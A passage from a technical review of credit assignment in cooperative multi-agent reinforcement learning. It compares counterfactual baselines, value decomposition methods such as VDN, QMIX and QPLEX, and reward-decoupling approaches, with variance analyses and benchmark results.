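| 5 marines | 63% | 67% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 65% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27% | 36% | 39% | 47% |

Comparing the last two columns gives the fairest test of the counterfactual baseline, which added 4 to 10 percentage points. Moving from separate critics to central ones added more, except with five marines. These teams are small, so there is little cross-agent noise for the baseline to remove. Part of the baseline's gain may also come from using one network to compute both the Q-value and the baseline, since errors in separate networks for Q and V do not cancel.

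### What an exact baseline removes

Suppose again that N agents each choose 0 or 1 with even odds and G is the sum of their choices. With the others' choices fixed, the average of G over agent i's two options is the others' total plus 1/2. Subtracting it leaves a_i − 1/2, and multiplying by the score gives

(a_i − 1/2)² = 1/4

The estimate equals the true gradient in every trial, so its variance is zero for any N, compared with (N − 1)/16 when the agent subtracts only the mean reward.

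Other rewards leave some noise. The table compares signal-to-noise ratios for one trial.

| Reward | Mean subtracted, N = 10 | Mean subtracted, N = 1,000 | Exact counterfactual baseline, N = 10 | Exact counterfactual baseline, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the choices | 0.33 | 0.032 | No noise | No noise |
| Square of the sum | 0.33 | 0.032 | 3.3 | 32 |
| 1 only if all choose 1 | 0.031 | Almost 0 | 0.044 | Almost 0 |

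For the square, the variance with the exact baseline is still (N − 1)/16, but the true gradient is N/4, so learning gets easier as the team grows. For the last reward, the baseline hardly helps, because agent i's choice still matters only when all its teammates choose 1.

Kuba and colleagues proved a general bound in their Theorem 2. It compares COMA with the decentralized estimate, which averages over the other agents' actions, and limits COMA's extra variance to

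(ε_i B_i)² / (1 − γ²)

Here ε_i is the largest absolute value of agent i's local advantage, and B_i is the largest norm of its score. This bound lacks the factor of N − 1 in Theorem 1, which applies without the baseline. In a one-step task, COMA's own variance also cannot exceed (ε_i B_i)², because the norm of its estimate never exceeds ε_i B_i. Both bounds can still change with N if ε_i does, as it does for the square of the sum.

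### The optimal baseline

The remaining variance can come from the agent's own exploration. Suppose every agent in the sum example now chooses 1 with probability 0.9. COMA's estimate is 0.01 when agent i chooses 1 and 0.81 when it chooses 0. The estimates average to the correct value, 0.09, but their standard deviation is 0.24 for any team size.

As in the earlier comparison of two averages, the remedy is to give the rare action more weight. Theorem 3 of Kuba and colleagues states that the baseline with the least variance is an average of Q over agent i's actions, with weights proportional to

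π_i(b | s) × (length of the score for b)²

In this example, the rare action again gets a weight of 0.9, and the estimate becomes 0.09 in every trial. Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues had already derived the same formula in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) for policies whose parts act independently given the state, including those of teams of agents.

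Computing the score's length for a whole neural network is expensive, because the network may have about 10,000 parameters. Kuba and colleagues therefore use the score with respect to the network's final outputs, which number about as many as the actions. They illustrate this with an agent that has three actions:

| Action | Probability | Value | Weight in the optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
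| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.43 |

COMA's baseline is 11.7, and the optimal baseline is about 43.7. The variance of the gradient estimate is 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the optimal one, so the agent needs about a third fewer trials with the optimal baseline to reach the same precision. By Theorem 4, the excess variance of any baseline is its squared distance from the optimal baseline times the average squared length of the score. For COMA's baseline, this is about 32² × 0.34, or roughly 350.

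The teammates' actions are fixed in this example, so all the variance comes from the agent's own choice. The improvement over COMA is therefore separate from the problem of dilution.

Kuba and colleagues also tested the optimal baseline in training, where it stabilized COMA and raised its rewards on three easy StarCraft maps. When they added the baseline to a version of MAPPO, the win rate on one harder map rose from zero to 90%. In four tasks where agents controlled parts of a simulated robot, the standard deviation of the gradient's length fell by only 3% to 9%, though performance improved in most of the tasks.

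They argue that the baseline becomes more effective as the number of agents grows, and report 40% less variation in the gradient's length with 27 agents. But the standard deviation fell by 67% in a battle with only three agents, so the reduction did not simply grow with team size. Their version of MAPPO also left out generalized advantage estimation, a standard way to reduce noise using V(s), because the optimal baseline needs Q. The gains may be smaller over MAPPO as researchers normally run it.

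### Does the noise still grow with N?

Yang and Liu disagree with Theorem 2. They write that the noise in each agent's signal still grows with the number of agents, N, under COMA, and they list COMA's gradient variance as proportional to N. They say COMA reduces the variance from an agent's own actions but does not suppress the noise from other agents. Kuba and colleagues conclude the reverse, that COMA reduces the noise from other agents but not the noise from the agent's own exploration.

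With an exact critic, Kuba and colleagues are right, even in a simple version of Yang and Liu's congestion game. Suppose N agents choose uniformly at random among N resources of capacity 1. Subtracting the mean reward gives a gradient variance of 2(N − 1)³/N², which rises from 5.1 with five agents to about 2,990 with 1,500. The exact counterfactual baseline gives 4(N − 1)³/N³, which rises only from 2.0 to 4.0 over the same range. Each resource attracts about one other agent on average, whatever the team size, so crowding at an agent's chosen resource varies by about the same amount.

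However, Kuba and colleagues assume that critics give exact values. COMA's critic has to learn those values from the global reward, which is diluted.

The sum example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 agents keep choosing with even odds, and the critic already knows the average reward and that G is a weighted sum of the choices. It only has to learn the 1,000 weights, all of which are really 1. After each trial, it adopts the smallest set of weights that fits every reward so far. COMA's gradient for agent i is then the learned weight for agent i, divided by four. After m trials, its signal-to-noise ratio is

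√(m / (N − m))

If an agent has no critic and instead subtracts the mean reward and averages its estimates over the same trials, its ratio is √(m / (N − 1)).

| Trials | Ratio without a critic | Ratio with the learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | No noise |

The learned critic is hardly better than no critic until the number of trials is a substantial fraction of the number of agents. After 1,000 trials, it has enough equations to solve for all 1,000 weights, and the noise disappears.

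The assumption of an exact critic therefore explains most of the disagreement. The baseline keeps the noise in the actor's update from growing with N, but the critic still needs more data as the team grows. No critic can avoid this entirely, because Bagnell and Ng's lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns only from the global reward. Yang and Liu are right that a larger team makes learning harder under COMA, but they are wrong about which noise the baseline removes.

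Learning a critic can still save a lot of data. The weights in this example stay the same when the policies change, so the critic can keep using old trials, whereas an agent without one needs fresh estimates after each update. In longer tasks the critic loses some of this advantage, because the values it has to predict change with the policies. A neural network critic without the built-in assumption that G is a weighted sum would usually need more data than this one.

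Foerster and colleagues expected centralized critics to be harder to train with many agents, but found that exploration was the main obstacle to scaling in the small teams they tested. Experiments have not settled how quickly a critic's errors grow as agents are added. Kuba and colleagues tested COMA only on the three easy maps, and Yang and Liu's training comparison used MAPPO and IPPO, not COMA.

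### Learned baselines in practice

Wu and colleagues ran a test that resembles a large team with a summed reward. A policy chose up to 2,000 numbers at once and received a higher reward the closer each number was to its target. Their learned baseline for each number depended on all the other numbers, much as COMA's baseline depends on the other agents' actions.

| Numbers to choose | Iterations, baseline using the other numbers | Iterations, ordinary baseline |
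|---|---|---|
| 12 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| 100 | 136 | 150 |
| 400 | 268 | 304 |
| 2,000 | 596 | 672 |

The learned baseline made no difference with 12 numbers and reduced the iterations by about a tenth in the larger problems. The iterations rose 4.4-fold with this baseline and 4.5-fold with the ordinary one when the problem grew from 100 numbers to 2,000, with the same error allowed per number. Noise may not explain all of this growth, because methods of this type often limit how far the whole policy can move in one update. But the learned baseline did not make learning time independent of the problem's size.

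In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) examined several reports that baselines work better when they depend on actions as well as states. They divided a single learner's gradient variance into parts due to the states it visits, the action it picks, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can improve on an ordinary one only by reducing the variance due to the action.

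In simulated robot tasks, the third part of the variance was often so large that even a perfect baseline would barely have helped. When generalized advantage estimation reduced that part, an exact baseline lowered the total variance. A learned version did no better than a learned baseline that used only the state, and both were far noisier than the exact one.

Tucker and colleagues then checked the code behind three of the earlier papers. The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled only one of two terms that had to balance, which biased the gradient. Without this bias, Q-Prop did about as well as the standard method it was meant to improve. Another paper's code fitted the baseline to the same data it then used to compute the gradient, which also causes bias. That paper had reported variance reductions of up to a millionfold, but its value function was poorly trained, and a baseline that used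 only the state gave a comparable reduction. The third paper's code had errors, and the method's advantage in the robot tasks disappeared after Tucker and colleagues corrected them.

These results do not refute COMA. Most of the baselines in the study depended on the learner's own action and so needed a correction term, which COMA's baseline does not. The study was also done without Wu and colleagues' code, and it did not test teams. In a large team, the variance due to actions includes the cross-agent noise, so there is more variance for an accurate baseline to remove. The results do show that a learned baseline can lose most of the benefit of an exact one.

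### COMA on later benchmarks

COMA did poorly once researchers compared it with a wider range of methods. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) reported that COMA won 7% of battles with 10 marines against 11, while QMIX won 97%. With 27 marines against 30, COMA never won, and QMIX won 49% of the time.

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that COMA performed poorly on four of the five easy maps. Even independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns from the global reward without trying to assign credit, significantly outperformed it on average across all 14 maps. The paper attributes this gap to data efficiency. Q-learning methods can reuse old experience many times, whereas COMA learns from data collected under its current policies.

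Reuse of old experience cannot be the whole explanation, because MAPPO discards old experience, as COMA does, and later matched or beat QMIX on many of these maps. MAPPO subtracts an estimate of V(s), much like the central critic for V that COMA had outperformed in 2017. MAPPO's better results may come from more careful tuning and from making several updates with each batch of data, so they do not show that a counterfactual baseline is harmful.

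## Value decomposition under a global reward

QMIX, which won far more StarCraft battles than COMA, is a value decomposition method. These methods learn a value function for each agent and combine them into one for the whole team. Only the combined function has to match the global reward. After training, each agent acts on its own value function.

### Adding up the agents' values

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the simplest version, VDN, which assumes that the value of a joint action is roughly a sum:

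Q(s, a) ≈ Σ_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)

Here o_i is everything agent i has observed so far. A training update has three steps:

1. Each agent's network gives a value for the action that the agent took, and the algorithm adds these values up.
2. The algorithm compares the sum with a target y, which is the global reward plus the discounted value of the team's best next joint action.
3. It moves every agent's value by the same fraction of the error, y − Σ_i Q_i.

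The second step doesn't require a search through all joint actions, because the maximum of such a sum is the sum of the agents' separate maxima (*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Suppose three agents' values are 2, 3 and 5, and the target is 7. The sum is 10, so the error is −3, and all three values move down by the same amount. Three independent Q-learners with the same values would each update toward the full 7, so all three values would move up.

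From agent i's side, the error is

[y − Σ_{j≠i} Q_j(o_j, a_j)] − Q_i(o_i, a_i)

Agent i therefore learns to predict the bracketed part, which is the target minus what the other agents' values already account for. In a one-step task, y is G and the subtracted term depends only on the other agents' actions, so the bracketed part is a difference utility, and errors in the other agents' values only add noise to it.

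The equal correction also limits the step size. If each of N agents moves its value by a fraction α of the error, the sum moves by Nα times the error. A step size of 0.1 corrects the sum exactly in a team of ten, but in a team of a hundred it moves the sum by ten times the error.

### The lazy agent

Sunehag and colleagues designed VDN partly to avoid what they call the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and a second then learns to do little, because its exploration interferes with the first and lowers the team's reward. In their example, two soccer players are rewarded for the number of goals their team scores. The weaker scorer's shots have worse results on average, so that player learns not to shoot.

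Laziness differs from both free riding and dilution. The weaker player gains nothing by saving effort, and it correctly detects that its shots currently make the team score fewer goals. It would have to play badly for a while to become useful. A difference utility wouldn't help by itself, because it ranks the player's actions in the same order as G.

In the experiments, two agents moved through small mazes, and each agent saw only a 5 × 5 window. In Fetch, the agents carried items back to a drop point, and the team earned 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. In Switch, they had to pass each other in narrow corridors. Fetch and Switch each had three maps, and a third game, Checkers, had one. Sunehag and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of the seven tasks, for 50,000 episodes per run. They report scores relative to the best method on each task. Value decomposition performed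 much better than independent learners or a single central learner.

Value decomposition did not always prevent laziness. On the Fetch map with one corridor, one of the VDN agents was still lazy when the agents had separate networks. Agents that shared one network and each received an identity number learned that task perfectly.

In Fetch, the learned values also divided the credit sensibly. Each agent's value spiked just before that agent made a delivery, although the whole team received the reward. But these results are weak evidence about dilution because the teams had only two agents. Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams to future work.

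### Credit for an average effect

Fitting a sum to the global reward gives each agent credit for its average effect. Consider two agents in a one-step task who choose their actions independently. When the squared error is as small as possible, the errors average zero over all the trials in which agent 1 took action A. Agent 1's value for A must therefore equal the average G in those trials minus the average of agent 2's values. The second average is the same whatever agent 1 does, so

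Q_1(A) − Q_1(B) = (average G after A) − (average G after B)

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, proved the general result. With N agents, each action's value is

Q_i(s, a_i) = (average target when agent i takes a_i) − ((N − 1)/N) × (average target overall)

plus a term that does not depend on the action and cancels in the sum. The theorem assumes that the agents explore independently, that they try every action, and that each agent's observation is enough to identify the state.

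Wang and colleagues call this "implicit counterfactual credit assignment" and compare it to difference rewards and COMA. The factor (N − 1)/N makes the credits add up to the team's value. If every joint action earns 1, each agent gets a credit of 1/N, whereas COMA's advantage is 0.

The comparison holds only on average. Aristocrat utility and COMA measure an action's effect given what the teammates actually did. The additive fit averages that effect over all the actions they might have taken, so it loses any information about which actions work well together.

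### A game in which the average misleads

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses a two-agent game to show how much this can matter. Each agent picks A, B or C, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If both agents pick at random, an agent that takes A earns (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3 on average, while B and C each earn −4. The overall average is −40/9, or −4.4. By the formula above, A is worth −5.3 + 2.2 = −3.1 to each agent, and B and C are worth −1.8. Adding the two agents' values gives the best additive fit:

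| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | −6.2 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Agent 1: B | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Agent 1: C | −4.9 | −3.6 | −3.6 |

The best pair of actions gets the lowest value, so the agents choose B or C and earn 0 instead of 8. When Son and colleagues trained VDN for 20,000 steps of random play, its values differed slightly from the exact fit, but its agents also chose a pair worth 0.

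Independent learners would make the same mistake, because they compare the same two averages, −5.3 and −4. The sum removes noise from each agent's comparison but leaves the two averages the same.

The outcome depends on how often the agents try A. If each takes A with probability p, A earns 20p − 12 on average and the other actions earn −12p, so A looks better once p exceeds 0.375. Random play gives p = 1/3, just below that threshold. Agents that already favour A will keep choosing it, and agents that favour B or C will keep avoiding it.

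For longer tasks, Wang and colleagues proved that VDN has at least one stable solution with the best policy if the agents collect data with their current policies and explore little enough. This guarantees only that agents near the best policy can stay there. They also constructed a task with two agents and two states in which VDN's values grow without limit when it learns from random play.

### QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX

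VDN's successors combine the agents' values more flexibly while trying to preserve a property that Son and colleagues named Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. IGM holds when the joint action with the highest team value is the one in which each agent takes its own highest-valued action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that agents then need no communication or tie-breaking rule when they act. IGM is a much weaker condition than additivity. In the game above, values of 1 for A and 0 for B and C satisfy IGM.

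QMIX requires that the team's value never falls when an agent's value rises:

∂Q/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX combines the agents' values through a mixing network with non-negative weights. A second network sets those weights from the full state, which is available only during training. QMIX can represent any team value function for which an agent's ranking of its own actions does not depend on what the others do at the same moment, provided the agent observes enough to know the ranking. This is the condition under which a reward can be both factored and infinitely learnable.

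*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two agents and two actions, where the team receives a reward of 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if one does, and 0 if neither does. QMIX can fit these rewards exactly, but the best additive fit, the kind VDN uses, values the best pair of actions at 6.5. In a two-step version, one agent first chooses between this game and one that always gives 7. VDN learned to choose the game that gives 7, while QMIX learned to choose the other game and received 8.

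In the 3×3 game, QMIX also failed. Son and colleagues found that it gave about −8 to every pair that includes A and about 0 to the rest. The monotonic condition does not force this failure, because a function that gives 8 to the best pair and −6 to the other eight also satisfies it and has a total squared error of 288, compared with 320 for QMIX's solution. Training settled on the worse fit, probably because A had the lower average reward early on and the agents' rankings of their actions were hard to reverse later.

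QTRAN learns the team's value Q(s, a) with a separate, unrestricted network and then fits the agents' values to it. Their sum has to match Q at the agents' preferred joint action and must not fall below it anywhere else:

Σ_i Q_i(a_i) − Q(s, a) + V = 0 at the preferred joint action, and ≥ 0 at all others

V corrects for what the agents cannot observe. In the 3×3 game, Son and colleagues found that QTRAN valued the best pair at 8.0 and A with B at about 6.1. The true value of A with B is −12, but the error is harmless because 6.1 is still below 8. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that QTRAN's proofs show that it satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every function that does. It can do so in a finite task with one best joint action in each situation, because shrinking the differences between each agent's values far enough always meets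 both conditions. But small differences are hard to learn, and QTRAN enforces its conditions only through penalties during training, so the trained networks may violate them.

QPLEX builds IGM into the network itself. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, write V_i for agent i's highest value and combine the agents as follows:

Q(s, a) = Σ_i V_i + Σ_i λ_i(s, a) × [Q_i(a_i) − V_i], with every λ_i > 0

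The terms in square brackets are never positive, so the team's value is highest when every agent takes its own best action. The weights λ_i can depend on the whole joint action, which lets QPLEX represent every function that satisfies IGM, given large enough networks. In the 3×3 game, suppose the V_i add up to 8 and each agent values B and C at 1 less than A. When only one agent doesn't choose A, a weight of 20 on that agent's term gives 8 − 20 = −12, and when neither does, a weight of 4 on each term gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0.

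This flexibility also helped in training. With data from random play, QPLEX and QTRAN learned stable values in the two-state task, while VDN's values grew without limit. In their study of value factorization, Wang and colleagues proved that repeated exact fitting with the full IGM class always converges to the optimal values, under the same assumption about observations. The proof leaves out sampling error, which has the largest effect in large teams.

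### What the sum saves

VDN's target still contains the effects of every agent's action, but learning is easier because VDN's additive fit accounts for most of them. With 20 agents and five actions each, a full table of values has about 95 trillion entries per state, while an additive fit has only 81 independent numbers to learn.

The benefit is easiest to see when G is the sum of N agents' 0/1 choices. Suppose the average reward is known and each agent has to learn only the effect of choosing 1. Every true effect is 1, and every estimate starts at 0. After each trial, VDN spreads the correction evenly across the agents so that its prediction matches that trial's reward exactly. The average squared error of the estimates then shrinks by a fraction 1/N per trial. If independent agents instead compare the average G when they chose 1 with the average when they chose 0, their average squared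 error is about (N − 1)/m after m trials. The table shows both errors for 1,000 agents.

| Trials | Squared error, independent averages | Squared error, additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 2,300 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 4,600 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The additive fit does better because each agent's estimate improves the others'. As the estimates become more accurate, less of the teammates' variation remains in the error. A team of ten needs only 22 trials to reach a squared error of 0.10, but the number of trials still grows in proportion to N. Bagnell and Ng's lower bound also applies here, so no decomposition of the global reward can avoid this growth entirely.

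For rewards that are not sums, the part of G that depends on combinations of actions stays in the error as noise, and the amount of noise depends heavily on the reward. The next table assumes that the agents choose 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Reward | Variance left after the best additive fit, N = 10 | Variance left after the best additive fit, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the choices | 0% | 0% |
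| Square of the sum | 4.3% | 0.05% |
| 1 only if all choose 1 | 99% | Almost 100% |

In the 3×3 game, 98% of the variance remains. QPLEX can represent what VDN leaves out, but it has to learn weights that may differ for every joint action. In the worst case, the number of joint actions it must learn about again grows exponentially with the number of agents. A richer decomposition can therefore correct a biased ranking, but it needs more data.

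Noise from outside the team also remains, although QMIX can adjust its prediction for conditions that are visible in the state.

### Tests with larger teams

The standard StarCraft results show no simple decline in win rate as team size grows. The table gives median win rates from *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

| Battle | Agents | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX |
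|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 2 | 7% | 21% | 58% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 5 | 49% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 8 | 10% | 84% | 97% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 10 | 34% | 97% | 97% |
| 20 zerglings and 4 banelings on each side | 24 | 99% | 94% | 85% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 27 | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Learning directly from the global reward worked best with 24 agents, but both that method and VDN failed completely with 27. The difficulty of the battle evidently matters more than the number of agents. The agents also shared one network, which leaves less dilution for a decomposition to reduce. MAPPO later won most of the 27-agent battles without a decomposition.

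QMIX's advantage over VDN came only partly from its ability to represent more functions, and access to the full state also helped. In tests on battles with two, eight and ten agents, the mixing network combined the agents' values almost linearly at nearly every step. A version with two linear layers did almost as well as the full method, while a version with one linear layer did worse on the two harder maps.

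Wang and colleagues compared QPLEX with other decomposition methods on 17 StarCraft battles with 2 to 27 agents. QPLEX's median win rate, averaged over the battles, was at least 10 percentage points above the others'. QTRAN, which had solved the 3×3 game, did worst. Wang and colleagues suggest that its approximate version of IGM gives the agents poor actions to explore with. Tuning may account for some differences between methods, since *SPECTra* (2025) cites work in which a well-tuned QMIX beat several of its successors on StarCraft.

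Tasks that punish failed coordination are harder for the restricted methods. Son and colleagues simulated predators that earned a reward of 1 when at least two caught a prey together and were penalized when one caught it alone. VDN and QMIX agents cooperated to a limited extent with two predators and a high penalty, but with four predators they ran away from the prey. This is the same problem as in the 3×3 game, in a longer task, because each predator's average reward for approaching depends on whether a teammate joins it.

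Value decomposition can work well when success requires nearly every agent. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested agents that maintain the components of a system. VDN and QMIX found the best policy when the system needed all four components, or three of the four, to work, but they were less successful with more redundancy. With so few agents, a reward that depends on all of them still comes often enough to learn from.

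Recent tests with up to 16 agents give some support to decomposition. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026) compared methods for sharing radio resources among vehicles. Most did about equally well with four and eight agents. With 16, independent Q-learning fell to 0.84 of the reference score, while VDN reached 0.96 and QMIX 0.95. Decomposition would produce this gap if it removed some cross-agent noise. However, MAPPO and IPPO both scored 1.00 with 16 agents, so noise in the global reward was not what kept the Q-learning methods below the reference score. The number of possible joint actions also grew with the number of agents.

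*PairVDN* (2025) found a similar ordering in a task called Box Jump. With eight agents, all the methods performed alike. With 16, independent Q-learning became ineffective and QMIX, which is more flexible than VDN, became unstable, but VDN still worked. PairVDN, which adds up values for pairs of agents instead of single agents, matched VDN in 400-step episodes and did better in 1,000-step episodes, where its agents stayed together for longer.

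*MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) reports a steeper decline for QMIX. QMIX scored 3.25 with two robots after 20 million steps, 2.10 with four after 30 million, and 1.45 with six after 40 million. But each team worked in a different warehouse, so larger maps and longer routes may explain much of the drop.

In *VAST*, Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2021) argue that decomposition works for only a handful of agents in most domains. They suspect that a single function combining every agent's value becomes a bottleneck as the team grows, so they propose dividing the value among sub-teams whose membership can change. The function then has fewer values to combine, but agents in the same sub-team still have to separate their own effects from one another's.

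## Rewarding agents only for what they can affect

Many global rewards are sums of local rewards r_j, one per agent, such as the number of packets that each user of a wireless network delivers. If the environment provides these separately, agent i can leave out the ones that its action a_i cannot change. This removes their noise from its policy gradient estimate without changing the expected gradient, because rewards unrelated to a_i contribute zero on average. If each agent affects only a few others, the remaining noise no longer grows with N.

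Unlike a difference utility, this remedy doesn't need the value of G for actions the agent did not take. But a designer or an algorithm has to decide which rewards to drop, and a wrong decision can change which action looks best.

### A neglected side effect

Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, and the aim is to minimize their total travel time. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes times the fraction of drivers on it. If 800 others are on the short road, agent i needs 48 minutes there, 12 fewer than on the long road. But joining them delays each of the 800 by 3.6 seconds, or 48 minutes in total, so the total travel time rises by 36 minutes.

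Suppose each of the other agents takes the short road with probability 0.8, independently in every trial. The table shows how many times agent i must try each road before the gap between them equals two standard errors.

| Private reward | Road it favours | Trials of each road |
|---|---|---|
| Own travel time | Short (wrong) | 1 |
| Total travel time, G | Long (right) | About 1,280 |
| Difference utility | Long (right) | 1 |

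An agent's own travel time has high learnability but is not factored, so a driver rewarded for it quickly learns the wrong behavior. If all the drivers learn from it, nearly everyone ends up on the short road and takes about 60 minutes, whereas an even split would average 45.

Agent i has only a tiny effect on each of its 800 teammates, so a rule that ignores teammates it barely affects would leave all of them out of its reward. A correct rule would have to include everyone, since any of the others may be on the short road, and the reward would still be G. The difference utility does better here because it cancels the noise within each driver's travel time and keeps agent i's effect on it.

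### Learning which teammates matter

Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, let a neural network decide which rewards to drop. Their method takes the agents' states, actions and separate rewards, and adds these steps to MAPPO:

1. A critic predicts each agent's future reward from everyone's states and actions. An attention weight w_ji, computed from the states, controls how much agent i's action can influence the prediction for agent j.
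2. If w_ji is below a small threshold, the algorithm drops agent j's reward from agent i's advantage. The agents that remain form agent i's relevant set, R_i.
3. Another critic, V_i, predicts the relevant set's total future reward from all the states and the other agents' actions. Like COMA's baseline, it does not use agent i's own action.
4. The algorithm builds agent i's advantage from the error at each time step:

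δ_i = Σ_{j∈R_i} r_j + γV_i(next step) − V_i(this step)

The threshold can cause the kind of mistake that the drivers make, and so can a "soft" version that multiplies each r_j by w_ji instead of keeping or dropping it. An agent's own reward always has a weight of 1. If a teammate's reward has a weight of 0.2, the agent will choose an action that raises its own reward by 1 even if it lowers the teammate's by 4.

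Timing is another source of bias, because the formula uses a new relevant set at every step. In the earlier gate example, the teammate is in agent i's relevant set at step 1, when agent i opens the gate, but not at step 2, when the teammate collects the reward, so agent i gets no credit for opening the gate.

The largest test had 24 agents in three teams of eight. Agents moved to assigned goals and lost reward for colliding with teammates. The trained critic's weights on agents from other teams, averaged over 5,000 episodes, were near zero. If all the agents' rewards are equally noisy and independent, dropping the other two teams' rewards removes two-thirds of the variance. Kapoor and colleagues also estimated gradients from 100 batches of data at several points in training, and found that their method tended to avoid MAPPO's spikes in gradient variance.

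Over five runs per task, the soft version did best on every task but one, where QMIX beat it. The other tasks included hunting with eight pursuers and small StarCraft-style battles. They differed in much more than team size, so these results do not show how the benefit grows with N. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method may help little when most agents affect one another.

They also tested a version for environments that report only G. This version trains a critic to predict the team's return, then divides the return among the agents in proportion to the average attention each agent's action receives. An agent whose mistakes have a large effect on G could receive a lot of attention and therefore a large share. As with TAR², an agent may also gain by increasing its share while the total return falls.

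### Following influence through time

The dependence graph of Le and Ta avoids the problem with the gate by tracking when an agent's influence can arrive. The graph has an edge from agent i to agent j if agent i can affect agent j's next state, and the edges can change as the agents move. T_ij is the number of steps before agent i's influence can first reach agent j, directly or through others. Agent i then learns from

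Σ_j Σ_{k ≥ T_ij} γ^k r_j(k)

where k counts the steps since its action. It counts its own reward immediately and a neighbour's from the next step, and it never counts the reward of an agent that its influence cannot reach. The gate-opener keeps its credit, because the teammate's reward arrives after the influence does. Le and Ta prove that with the correct graph, the expected gradient is exactly the same as with the global reward.

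When the graph is unknown, two networks predict agent i's action. One uses only agent i's state, and the other also uses agent j's state before and after the action. If the extra information reduces the uncertainty, measured by entropy, to below 90% of its original level, the algorithm concludes that the action affected agent j and adds an edge.

This procedure can miss real influences, because it ignores effects that come from an agent's state instead of its action, and because an agent may enter from outside the area that another can observe. As a partial safeguard, the algorithm still gives rewards from unconnected agents about 5% of their normal weight. Le and Ta's bound on the gradient error is proportional to the graph's error times γ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 that factor is 9,900, so the bound guarantees little unless the graph is nearly perfect.

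Le and Ta tested learned graphs on six foraging tasks with two to four robots. The table gives a robust average of the scores.

| Algorithm | Local rewards | Global reward | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

In three of the tasks, at least two robots had to lift each item, but only the one with the highest level received the reward. Agents with purely local rewards failed to learn in two of these tasks. A helper receives nothing for lifting, so it has no reason to help unless its partner's reward also counts as its own.

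We can't learn much about dilution from teams this small. In another test, Le and Ta supplied the correct graph and varied the number of agents, and the advantage over the global reward widened as the team grew. But they added independent noise to every agent's reward, so the noise in the global reward grew with N by design. In six StarCraft-style battles, including one with 25 agents, the learned graph brought no overall improvement.

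### Cutting off distant agents

In a road or radio network, agents often affect only their neighbours directly. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, model such a system as a graph in which each agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' current states. The global reward is the average of the agents' local rewards. Each agent learns in two steps:

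1. It estimates its own future reward from the states and actions of agents within κ links, and fills in fixed values for everyone farther away.
2. It updates its policy using the estimates of the agents within κ links. The other agents' estimates do not depend on its action, so it can ignore them.

This works if an agent's future reward depends less and less on agents farther away. Influence crosses at most one link per time step, so agents more than κ links away cannot affect agent i's reward until step κ + 1. If each reward is between 0 and r̄, their total effect on the value Q_i is at most

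r̄γ^(κ+1) / (1 − γ)

Qu and colleagues use the term "exponential decay" for networks in which agents' effects on each other shrink exponentially with distance. They prove that, under this condition, their algorithm gets close to a policy that no small change can improve. The error shrinks exponentially in κ, the number of network links each agent's neighbourhood extends. The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood instead of the whole network.

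But the neighbourhood may have to be very large. The next table shows the κ needed to keep the error below 1% of the largest possible value, and how many agents the neighbourhood then includes on a square grid.

| Discount factor γ | Links needed, κ | Agents in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 3,785 |
| 0.99 | 458 | 420,445 |

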